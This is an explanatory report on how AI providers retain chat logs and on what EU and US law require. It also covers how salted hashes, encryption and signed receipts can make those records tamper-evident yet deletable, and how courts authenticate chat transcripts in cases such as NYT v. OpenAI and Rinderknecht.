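Some business customers don't want the provider to keep any copy of their conversations. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't retain prompts or responses after processing a request.

Zero retention has exceptions. If a customer uses OpenAI's feature for storing conversations on its servers, those conversations can stay there until the customer deletes them, even with zero retention switched on. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Google says that Gemini API customers who let the model use Google Search can't turn off the 30-day storage of prompts and answers.

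In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble using models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them.

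On August 19, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. It would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

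The headline of Willing's article overstates what Anthropic did. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period for Fable 5.2 and the models before it. Eligible customers can use zero retention for a limited time while Anthropic introduces the new system.

Both new systems could leave the customer with the only full copy. If the housing charity were such a customer, it could edit its log after the tenant complained, and the provider would have nothing to compare it with. Signed receipts like those in AEX would help. The charity would store the text with the provider's signature, and the provider wouldn't need to keep either.

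Anthropic does promise one "tamper-proof log", which records every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation and which reviewers can't suppress or modify. The log shows who read the conversations, so it wouldn't reveal a change to the conversations themselves. The promise covers tampering by reviewers, but leaves open whether someone with control of the whole system could rewrite the log.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

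The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. This category covers systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, grading exams, assessing creditworthiness and some police work. It also covers AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring how it operates in use.

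Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An input that produced no match isn't on the list. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A hiring tool's log might therefore contain an applicant's score and the time, but not the system prompt or the full text the model received.

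Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the online edition of the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so an employer that never receives the hiring tool's logs doesn't have to keep them. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

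Most of the conversations in the earlier sections fall outside these rules. A general chatbot that answers a question about a lease isn't high-risk, and neither is a companion chatbot or an agent that tidies a shared drive. Their providers have to make sure people know they're dealing with an AI, but that doesn't require logging the conversation. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably bring it within the high-risk rules, and could take on the provider's duties as well.

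### New dates and a new power to order retention

The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

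Systems launched before the December date get more time, possibly without limit. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027, the duties apply only if the tool's design changes significantly after that date, so the company could run it for years without the required logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also reduces the Act's obligations for AI in machinery.

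The Omnibus also gives more power to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy records and seal them during an inspection. A company that disobeys a retention order risks a fine.

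This power could cover ordinary chatbots, because it concerns compliance with any part of the Act that applies to them. But it can only preserve records that still exist. The Office can act up to five years after an infringement, while the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have nothing left to retain for most of that time.

### Does the Act require tamper evidence?

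Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside timestamps. Under its wording alone, a company could comply by keeping a plain log file that its own staff can rewrite.

Other duties arguably fill the gap. The logs are meant to provide traceability, which a rewritten log can't do. Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs that the system generated, and a company that edits them is arguably no longer keeping those logs. Article 15 also requires cybersecurity, and the AI Office can fine companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

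These rules probably make it unlawful to falsify a log, but a company can comply without giving anyone a way to detect changes. It could restrict access to the log, train its staff and keep backups, and a regulator would find it hard to argue that Article 12 also required a Merkle tree.

Article 15 is also mainly about attacks by unauthorized outsiders. A company could use Schneier and Kelsey's scheme to protect its log from these attacks and still be able to rewrite the entire log itself.

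Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain of its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity duty in Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start on December 11, 2027, requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorized and to report corrupted data. This is closer to a duty of tamper evidence than anything in Article 12. But a business that runs the product is probably its user, so a change it makes to its own log would be authorized.

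The argument is therefore fairly strong for protecting the log against intruders but weak for protecting it against its owner. The office manager whose agent deleted the contract would mostly suspect the owner.

### Two standards for logging

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Once the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers. A company may also comply without following the standard.

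Two standards that cover logging were still drafts in 2025. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. EN 18229-1 is a European standard written to support the AI Act, and it also covers transparency and human oversight. The Omnibus gives delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The published scope of ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. A shared information model would help investigators compare logs from several companies. It wouldn't show them whether someone had edited an entry unless the standard also required a hash chain and an outsider to hold its latest hash, and the scope doesn't mention either.

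A company that buys a logging product labeled "compliant with ISO/IEC 24970" before these standards are final should ask the seller which version it complies with.

### Record-keeping rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12. Conversations with an AI system can still fall under industry-specific rules, most of which predate chatbots. The table gives four examples.

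| Rule | Who has to comply | How long | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025 | Employers that use such systems, for example in hiring | Four years | None specified |
| Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with its current storage options since 2023 | Securities brokers and dealers | Three years for business communications | Storage that nobody can rewrite, or a full trail of changes |
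| Security Rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Six years for required documentation | Safeguards against improper alteration |
| 21 CFR Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in force since 1997 | Companies that keep FDA-required records electronically | Depends on the type of record | A time-stamped trail that preserves earlier entries |

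California's rule is the only one of the four written for automated decisions. It covers data that goes into or comes out of an automated decision system, including data about applicants. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants would have to keep the ranking and the data behind it for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum.

The SEC's rule matters most for tamper evidence. If a broker's chatbot tells a client which bonds to buy, the firm has to treat the exchange like any other business communication. It can store the exchange on a system that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing it, or on one that records each change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and lets the firm recreate the original. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has also suggested that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used.

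The FDA's rule similarly requires companies to use secure, time-stamped audit trails in which a later change does not hide the earlier entry. Neither rule prescribes cryptography, but both show that regulators can explicitly require changes to be visible when they want to. Article 12 does not state this requirement, which makes it harder to argue that it implies one.

Under both rules, the firm still controls its system, so a regulator would need another copy, such as the client's, to notice an entry that was false from the start.

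In health care, HIPAA requires organizations to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. If a hospital's chatbot uses patient records, the hospital needs to be able to see who used them. HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to required policies and other documentation, but it is less clear whether it applies to every raw log. A log of who opened a patient's file also doesn't have to include what the chatbot told the patient.

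### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

A court can immediately override a company's retention policy, as ChatGPT users learned in 2025. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers in the case wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and worried that people who used it to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

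On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs from then on, even when users deleted their chats or privacy law would have required deletion. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API traffic. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

Many users learned of this weeks later. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI confirmed that it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. A post on X asking "You’re telling me my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted" got more than a million views. OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place in June.

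OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025, and Wang approved the change on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

By then, the two sides were arguing about a different set of chats. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the case. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users.

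Wang refused to reconsider in December, reasoning that chats without any of the publishers' text could still matter because OpenAI's defense depended partly on what people used ChatGPT for. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, so OpenAI had to hand over the full sample, with a protective order limiting who could see it.

The production order covered 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so it can't have included chats that people started and deleted while the preservation order was in force. The production order mainly affected people who had never deleted anything.

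OpenAI's deletion promise had always contained an exception. On the page explaining its response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI promises to permanently delete chats within 30 days, but says it may keep them longer if the law or security requires it. Users could have read this, but they couldn't have known when a judge would use the exception. Anthropic and Google have similar exceptions, so a judge could also require them to keep their users' chats longer.

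Zero-retention customers were better protected because OpenAI had no copies of their chats to preserve. The order also couldn't recover chats that OpenAI had finished deleting before May 2025. Users therefore can't assume that deleting a chat will erase it, or that a court order will come in time to preserve one they need as evidence.

The publishers also had to rely on OpenAI to draw the sample and remove the identifying details. If OpenAI had regularly published signed roots of its logs from the start, the publishers could have used them to check the original chats but not the de-identified copies, because removing a single name changes the hash of the text.

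## Can a tamper-evident record respect deletion and privacy?

A hash chain makes any later change to a log visible, including one the law requires. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about her rights at work. The chatbot asks whether she is pregnant, and she answers "Yes". A year later she asks the provider to delete the conversation. In a plain hash chain, a reader needs the text of each message to check its hash. Once the provider deletes the conversation, the reader can't tell a lawful deletion from an attempt to hide something.

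### The right to erasure and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, often gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. A company may still keep data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

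If the employee were suing the provider over the chatbot's advice, the provider could probably refuse to delete the conversation until the case was over. But it would struggle to justify keeping everyone's chats in case somebody sued, because the exception covers only data necessary for a claim.

The exception for legal obligations, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. It would cover the AI Act's duty to keep logs of high-risk systems, but not the New York court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats in 2025. OpenAI would have needed another ground to keep European users' chats, such as the exception for legal claims.

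The GDPR can also help people who want a record kept. Under Article 18, they can ask an organization to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. In the EU, the tenant who lost a deposit could ask the housing charity to keep its log before the log expires.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has considered append-only records mainly in connection with blockchains. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying. A company that didn't plan for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. The regulators want companies to store the text elsewhere and put only a proof of its existence on the chain, such as a commitment or a hash made with a secret key.

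The guidelines aren't entirely consistent, because they also advise against storing hashed personal data on a blockchain, though that warning probably concerns plain hashes. They apply only in part to a chain that one company runs for itself, as an AI provider's log would usually be, but the EDPB suggests that the same precautions could be useful there.

*Statement on EDPB Guidelines 02/2025*, a response to the 2025 draft, argues that such advice disproportionately restricts private uses of blockchains, including timestamping. The restriction seems mild for timestamping, since a timestamp works just as well on a hash that hides the text.

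### Guessing a one-word message

Plain hashes don't hide short texts. Suppose an outsider has the hash of the employee's answer, c41d, perhaps because it was next to another user's message in a Merkle tree. The outsider can hash the likely answers and compare (the hashes are invented):

| Guess | Hash |
|---|---|
| "No" | 70b2 |
| "Not sure" | 19ae |
| "Yes" | c41d |

An outsider can hash guesses until one matches a recorded hash. A computer can try every word in a dictionary in less than a second. Including the previous hash in the calculation, as a hash chain does, doesn't prevent this if the outsider has the whole list of hashes.

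A secret random value, as in the commitments described earlier, prevents this. Cryptographers call it a salt, written here as r:

c = H(r ‖ "Yes")

The outsider now has to guess r as well. If r is a four-digit number, that takes at most 10,000 attempts per word, which is still trivial. If r is 32 random bytes, there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far too many for any computer to try.

The EDPB says unsalted hashes generally don't protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain. It also treats a salted hash as personal data. But it accepts that once the company deletes a long, random salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text. This assumes that the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure.

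The design by Xing and colleagues has no separate salt. Each entry's hash covers the model settings, which include a random number that could serve as a salt if it were long and secret. But the paper describes this number as a setting for reproducing the model's output, and the researchers left it out of their tests.

### Deleting a message without breaking the chain

The provider can build the chain from salted hashes instead of the messages themselves:

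cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

Deleting message 2 means erasing the text m₂ and the salt r₂ but keeping c₂. A reader can still calculate h₂ from h₁ and c₂, and so check the rest of the chain. The reader learns that message 2 existed, but not its contents.

After the deletion, only someone who saved both the text and the salt can prove what the message said. If the employee saved both, a court can recompute c₂ and find it in the log. If she saved only the text, the court can't check it against the log. A provider that offers exports should therefore include the salts. It also has to erase its own backups of them, because anyone who finds r₂ can start guessing the message again.

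The same method works for single sentences. If OpenAI had committed to each sentence separately, it could have removed the sentences with identifying details from the 20 million chats it gave *The New York Times* and the other publishers, and they could still have checked the rest.

Whether the leftover hash counts as personal data can depend on who has it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) allow the same data to be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. A witness that receives one root for a million chats probably has no personal data, but the provider, which has the texts and salts, does. Under the draft, a contract that forbids the witness from trying to guess the texts can supplement technical protection but not replace it. Anonymous data can become personal again as methods of identifying people improve. The draft was open for comment until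 October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### Destroying the key

Providers may have copies of a conversation in several data centers and backups, and deleting them all can take time. If a provider encrypts each conversation with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once. The log can contain a hash of the encrypted text, so the remaining entries still pass their checks. If the employee kept the key and an encrypted copy, she could still prove what was said in the conversation. Without the key, outsiders can prove only that some encrypted data existed.

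Encryption often reveals the length of a text. "Yes" has three letters and "No" has two, so an outsider who sees the encrypted answer may be able to tell which it is without breaking the encryption. The provider can prevent this by padding messages to a few standard sizes. Hashes don't have this problem because they are all the same length.

The EDPB warns that encrypted text stays unreadable only until someone breaks the algorithm or obtains a leaked key, and that even the best encryption will become outdated over the life of a permanent blockchain. Encrypted conversations should therefore stay in storage that the provider can eventually wipe, and blockchains and outside witnesses should receive only hashes.

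Some commitments hide a text even from someone with unlimited computing power. The regulators consider what remains of such a commitment useless once the company has deleted the text and the random value. Torben Pedersen described one in 1991. A later version of it uses two public points, G and K, on an elliptic curve:

C = m·G + r·K

Here m is a number calculated from the text. For any other text there is a different r that gives the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about the text. But anyone who finds the number k for which K = k·G can calculate that r and claim to have committed to the other text. Finding k is believed to be infeasible today, but a large quantum computer could do it. A Pedersen commitment therefore protects privacy permanently but may stop being reliable proof. With a salted hash, both privacy and proof depend on the hash function, which will probably stay secure for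 longer.

### Marking a deletion

In the system Xing and colleagues propose, a marker with the old root and the time of deletion replaces a deleted conversation. The user's device has to sign the new account root, so the provider can't pass off its own deletion as the user's unless its app misuses the user's key. This requirement also makes automatic deletion awkward, because a service that removes chats after 18 months needs one of the user's devices to be online to sign.

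The researchers leave the choice between removing the text and hiding it to the provider's storage policy and the applicable law. Only removal would satisfy an erasure request, but the marker looks the same in both cases. None of the methods in this section can prove that the provider kept no copy.

The marker also reveals when the conversation was deleted. If the employee deleted it the day after a quarrel with her employer, the employer's lawyers could use the timing to suggest that she was hiding something. The marker stays with her account, so it is probably personal data itself. The design has no operation for deleting a whole account.

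Xing and colleagues also want account roots and their signatures anchored publicly. If the provider published every new root, anyone who knew the employee's public key could see when she used the chatbot. The EDPB counts public keys as personal data when they can identify someone, and applies retention limits to them. The provider could avoid most of these problems by combining all accounts in one tree and publishing only that tree's root, for example every ten minutes.

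### Revealing selected parts

The employee might keep the conversation but show a court only one answer. If each message has its own salt, she can reveal that answer and its salt and provide only hashes for the rest. The court can see how many messages she withheld and where they were. This is fairer to the court than a fragment that hides its gaps, but the number of messages after a question about pregnancy may itself be revealing.

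| Method | What someone can still prove after deletion | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash held by an outsider | That a saved copy is genuine | Short messages, through guessing |
| Salted hash, with the provider's salt destroyed | That a saved copy is genuine, if its owner also kept the salt | That a message existed, and its position |
| Encrypted text, with the provider's key destroyed | What the text said, if someone kept the key and a copy | Number of messages, and their length without padding |
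| Deletion marker | That a complete saved copy is genuine, and when the deletion took place | That a chat took place |
| Selected parts | What the revealed parts said, if someone kept them with their salts | Number and position of the hidden parts |

The log also reveals when each entry was made if it includes timestamps.

### Conversations that prove nothing to outsiders

Some cryptographers have deliberately made conversations impossible to prove. In 2004 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer presented Off-the-Record Messaging, a protocol meant to make online chat more like private conversation. Two people share a secret key and use it to add an authentication code to each message. As with the tenant's TLS recording, the code is proof to the recipient but not to an outsider, because the recipient could have made it with the same key. The protocol also publishes old authentication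 keys, so that anyone could have forged the earlier messages.

By contrast, Xing and colleagues propose a design for AI chats in which neither the user nor the provider should be able to disown a signed conversation.

The ability to verify a message later can hurt the person who wrote it. Many mail services sign outgoing email to fight spam and forgery, and the signatures can remain checkable for years. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to publish its old signing keys, arguing that the signatures made stolen emails more valuable to thieves. A signed chat about a pregnancy would be worth more to a blackmailer than a text file that anyone could have typed.

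Civil-liberties advocates also argue for short retention, because nobody can steal or subpoena a record that no longer exists. People who expect a permanent, provable record may avoid asking about an illness, a debt or an abusive partner.

However, short retention periods and deniability also protect providers, because a user injured by dangerous advice may have only a screenshot, which the company can dispute.

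Much of this conflict disappears if the provider signs its answers and the user signs nothing, as with the AEX receipts. The signature then proves that the provider received a question and gave an answer, but not who typed the question. The provider's account data may still identify the user, so this approach protects users better against thieves than against a court that can order the provider to hand over that data.

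### Altman's proposal for AI privilege

Legal privilege keeps certain confidential conversations, such as those between a lawyer and a client, out of evidence. It doesn't require anyone to delete a record or leave it unsigned, so a conversation could be privileged even if its record can be verified.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in an interview with *The Atlantic* that society might create "some version of AI privilege", according to Business Insider. He raised the idea again in June 2025, weeks after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. White (2025), in *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*, quotes him as saying that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Business Today (2025) reports that in July Altman said people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that".

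OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company is asking policymakers for this protection and developing features that keep data private even from its own employees. The company wants exceptions, including automated monitoring for serious misuse.

White rejects the comparison with lawyers and doctors because a chatbot is only code: "We're not talking about beings here." But privilege exists mainly so that clients and patients can speak freely, so this objection doesn't settle the matter. A more important difference is that lawyers and doctors can lose their licenses for betraying a confidence, while an AI company may train on its users' chats if its terms allow it.

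OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* links Altman's position to his wish to avoid handing compromising user data to courts. If companies could invoke the privilege, they could use it to withhold evidence that their chatbots had harmed someone. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. If AI privilege likewise belonged to the user, the employee could keep her chat from her employer, and the tenant could still use a chat as evidence against the provider.

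Under current law, people can't count on their conversations with an AI being privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge refused to extend privilege to a defendant's chats with Claude.

### If only the user keeps the text

One compromise is to give the user the readable copy and leave the provider with only a commitment:

1. After each reply, the provider sends the user's device the text, the salt and a signed commitment.
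2. The provider adds the commitment to its log.
3. Once it no longer needs the text to detect abuse, for example after 30 days, the provider deletes the text and the salt.
4. In a dispute, the user reveals both, and anyone can check them against the commitment.

After step 3, an intruder or a court can obtain only hashes from the provider. If the user changes an answer, the check fails, and the provider can't deny an answer it gave. In Xing and colleagues' design, the server stores the text instead and the user's device needs to keep only the signed root, so a user who deletes a conversation without exporting it has no text left to show.

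The compromise depends on the user keeping the copy. If the employee's phone breaks, the commitment remains in the log, but nobody can show what it refers to. The provider could store an encrypted backup to which only she has the key. To guard against losing the key as well, she could split it among three people she trusts so that any two of them can recover it.

A user who hides the copy is harder to deal with. Suppose a man uses a chatbot one evening to draft threats against a former partner. After 30 days only he has the text, and he can say that he lost it. The provider's account data might show that he used the chatbot that evening, but not what he wrote. A court could order him to produce the conversation, but it might not be able to tell whether he was hiding it or had really lost it.

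In a lawsuit against the provider, the user could also quote the conversation selectively, and the provider would have deleted the omitted text. The provider could protect itself by making each commitment cover the full model input, so that the user has to reveal all of that input to prove the model gave a particular answer. That could expose private details about the user and other people that are irrelevant to the dispute.

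If the user dies, the family may be unable to unlock the only readable copy. The Raine and Garcia lawsuits each followed a teenage user's death. Users could name someone to receive the key, but a teenager is unlikely to do so.

For ordinary chats, the compromise still seems better than having the provider keep everything, because the user is usually the person most affected and can decide what to save. It works poorly when the provider's customer is a business. The company behind the office manager's agent would then have the only readable copy and the most to gain from losing it, so the manager would need a copy too. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may never have seen the exchange, so the employer should have to keep the text long enough for the applicant to challenge the decision.

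## How do courts decide whether a chat record is genuine and complete?

When someone offers a chat record in a US federal court, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If so, the jury sees the record and decides for itself whether it is genuine. Most states have similar rules, but small-claims courts, which would probably hear a dispute over the tenant's deposit, apply them loosely.

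### A low bar for admission

Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) requires whoever offers an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. The tenant can normally meet this standard by testifying, "I took this screenshot, and it shows what was on my screen," even if the judge has doubts. The provider can then cross-examine the tenant and offer its own log, and the jury decides whom to believe.

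Courts can also admit a record without such a witness. *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, a law review article, lists several ways to authenticate text messages that should also work for chats. The jury can compare the disputed messages with others already shown to be genuine. A party can show that the system recording the messages works accurately, or point to circumstantial evidence, such as a detail in the messages that only one person knew.

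Courts can also treat messages as authentic because the other side handed them over in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties exchange relevant documents. A company can hardly deny that a log from its own servers is its log, but the user still can't tell whether the log is complete.

Judges expect anyone who challenges a record to give a specific reason to doubt it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that a jury shouldn't see a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defense hadn't connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, cites that decision with approval. A lawyer who wanted to show a jury how to rewrite a ChatGPT answer in a browser would therefore need some reason to think that someone had rewritten the one in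 evidence. A different version in the provider's log would be an obvious reason, but the provider may have deleted the log by then.

### What a certificate and a matching hash prove

Since December 2017, two rules have let a written certificate replace a live witness. One of them, Rule 902(13), covers records from an electronic system "that produces an accurate result". According to *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, the rule combines an older way of authenticating computer output with the certificates that businesses already used for their records. For example, an engineer at OpenAI could describe in a certificate how ChatGPT stores conversations and certify that the attached printout came from that system.

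Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate has to give facts, not just a conclusion, and that the other side must receive both the certificate and the record in advance. In a criminal case, the defendant may still object that they cannot cross-examine a certificate.

Rule 902(14) covers copies. An expert copies the data from a phone and calculates the hash of the original. Before the trial, someone calculates the hash of the file the court will see. If the hashes match, a qualified person can certify that the copy is identical to the original. If they don't, the same person can certify that someone has altered the copy, according to *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)*.

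The changes a matching hash can rule out depend on who calculated the first hash and when. Suppose a tenant edits an exported chat on June 1, changing "three months" to "one month", and gives it to an expert to hash on June 2. In November, the hash of the court's copy matches the expert's. The match shows that the chat hasn't changed since the expert hashed it, but it doesn't rule out the tenant's earlier edit.

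| When someone first calculated the hash | What a match rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| When an expert copied the user's phone or file | Later changes by police, lawyers or experts | Earlier changes by the user |
| When the provider exported its log for the lawsuit | Changes after the export | Earlier changes to the stored record |
| When the provider sent the reply, with a signed copy of the hash going to the user | Later changes by either side | Anything the hash didn't cover, such as a hidden prompt |

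Courts will mostly see hashes from the first two rows, because no large provider appears to send users a signed hash with each answer.

A certificate should also specify which record it covers. "A true copy of the conversation" could mean the displayed transcript, the stored record or the model input. The opposing lawyer should ask whether the copy includes the system prompt, regenerated answers, replies the user edited, and any summaries from compaction, because a careful custodian can honestly certify a record that contains none of these.

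### Getting past the hearsay rule

A court can still exclude a genuine record if it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. Hearsay is rarely a problem for chats. A party's own words can be used against that party, so prosecutors can show a jury what a defendant typed. The tenant's record isn't hearsay either, because the tenant is using it to prove only that the chatbot said the notice period was one month, not that this was true.

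The Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, such as the model's answers. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The housing charity could offer its chatbot log under the hearsay exception for business records, which covers records that a business routinely makes at about the time of the events they describe. A custodian can certify that the log meets these conditions. The opponent can keep the log out by showing that its source or the circumstances in which it was made make it untrustworthy. The words that customers typed need a separate justification, because customers have no duty to the charity to be accurate.

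The exception assumes that a business has a reason to keep its records accurate because it depends on them. This assumption works well for a log of thousands of routine chats, but less well for a single conversation once the customer has threatened to sue, because the charity then also has a reason to change the record.

### Quoting part of a conversation

Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury hear any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness belongs with it. Since December 2023 this has applied even if the added material would otherwise be excluded as hearsay. If the tenant shows the jury only the answer "one month", the provider can immediately add the second answer, "three months".

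The rule helps only an opponent who has the rest of the conversation, or at least knows it exists. A judge might well accept that a hidden system prompt belongs with the answer it influenced, but the user would first have to find out about the prompt.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how much can depend on the unquoted parts of a chat record. OpenAI had already complained that the family quoted the chats selectively. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

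The count and the family's quotations could both be accurate, since the chatbot could have suggested getting help a hundred times and still given a harmful reply. The count is harder to check than a quotation because someone has to read the whole record and decide what qualifies as a suggestion to get help. A full reply urging the user to talk to someone, for example, is different from a standard line with a phone number.

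Rule 1006 lets a party summarize records that are too long to present in court, provided the other side can examine the originals. The family could therefore check any counts against the transcripts, but the public can't because OpenAI filed them under seal.

### Chats from phones, lawsuits and company reports

*The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 12". The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence that lawyers and police collect never becomes public.

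Chat records reach court in several ways. When a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In Florida, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. Governments can also request data, and OpenAI disclosed information from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. In many other cases, according to TechSpot, police can get the chats without asking the AI company.

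Searching a phone helps verify a chat record because investigators can compare what they find with the provider's log. If the two agree, a forger would have had to change both. The match is weaker evidence if the app displays chats from the server without storing them on the phone, since both copies then come from the provider.

In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, the best-known case of this kind, prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a fire on January 1, 2025, that flared up again a week later as the Palisades Fire and killed 12 people in Los Angeles. They showed the jury a prompt he had entered into ChatGPT six months before the fire (Ding and Weber, *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*, 2026). They also said investigators had found an AI-generated image of a burning city on his phone (Firehouse, *Feds Tell Jurors Revenge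 Reason for Deadly Palisades Fire*, 2026). The lead investigator testified that Rinderknecht had used ChatGPT to create images of environmental destruction (MyNewsLA, *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony*, 2026).

That jury deadlocked, with ten jurors favoring acquittal (Associated Press, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*, 2026), and the judge declared a mistrial in June. A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on November 20 (LAist, *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, 2026; CBS News, *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*, 2026). Eastman's *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, reports that jurors named his own testimony as key evidence.

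The chats may have contributed to the conviction, but most of the first jury saw them and wasn't persuaded. Proving that someone typed a prompt is much easier than proving their intentions from it. A person can ask for a picture of a burning city out of anger, boredom or an interest in art, and a signature on the prompt wouldn't show which.

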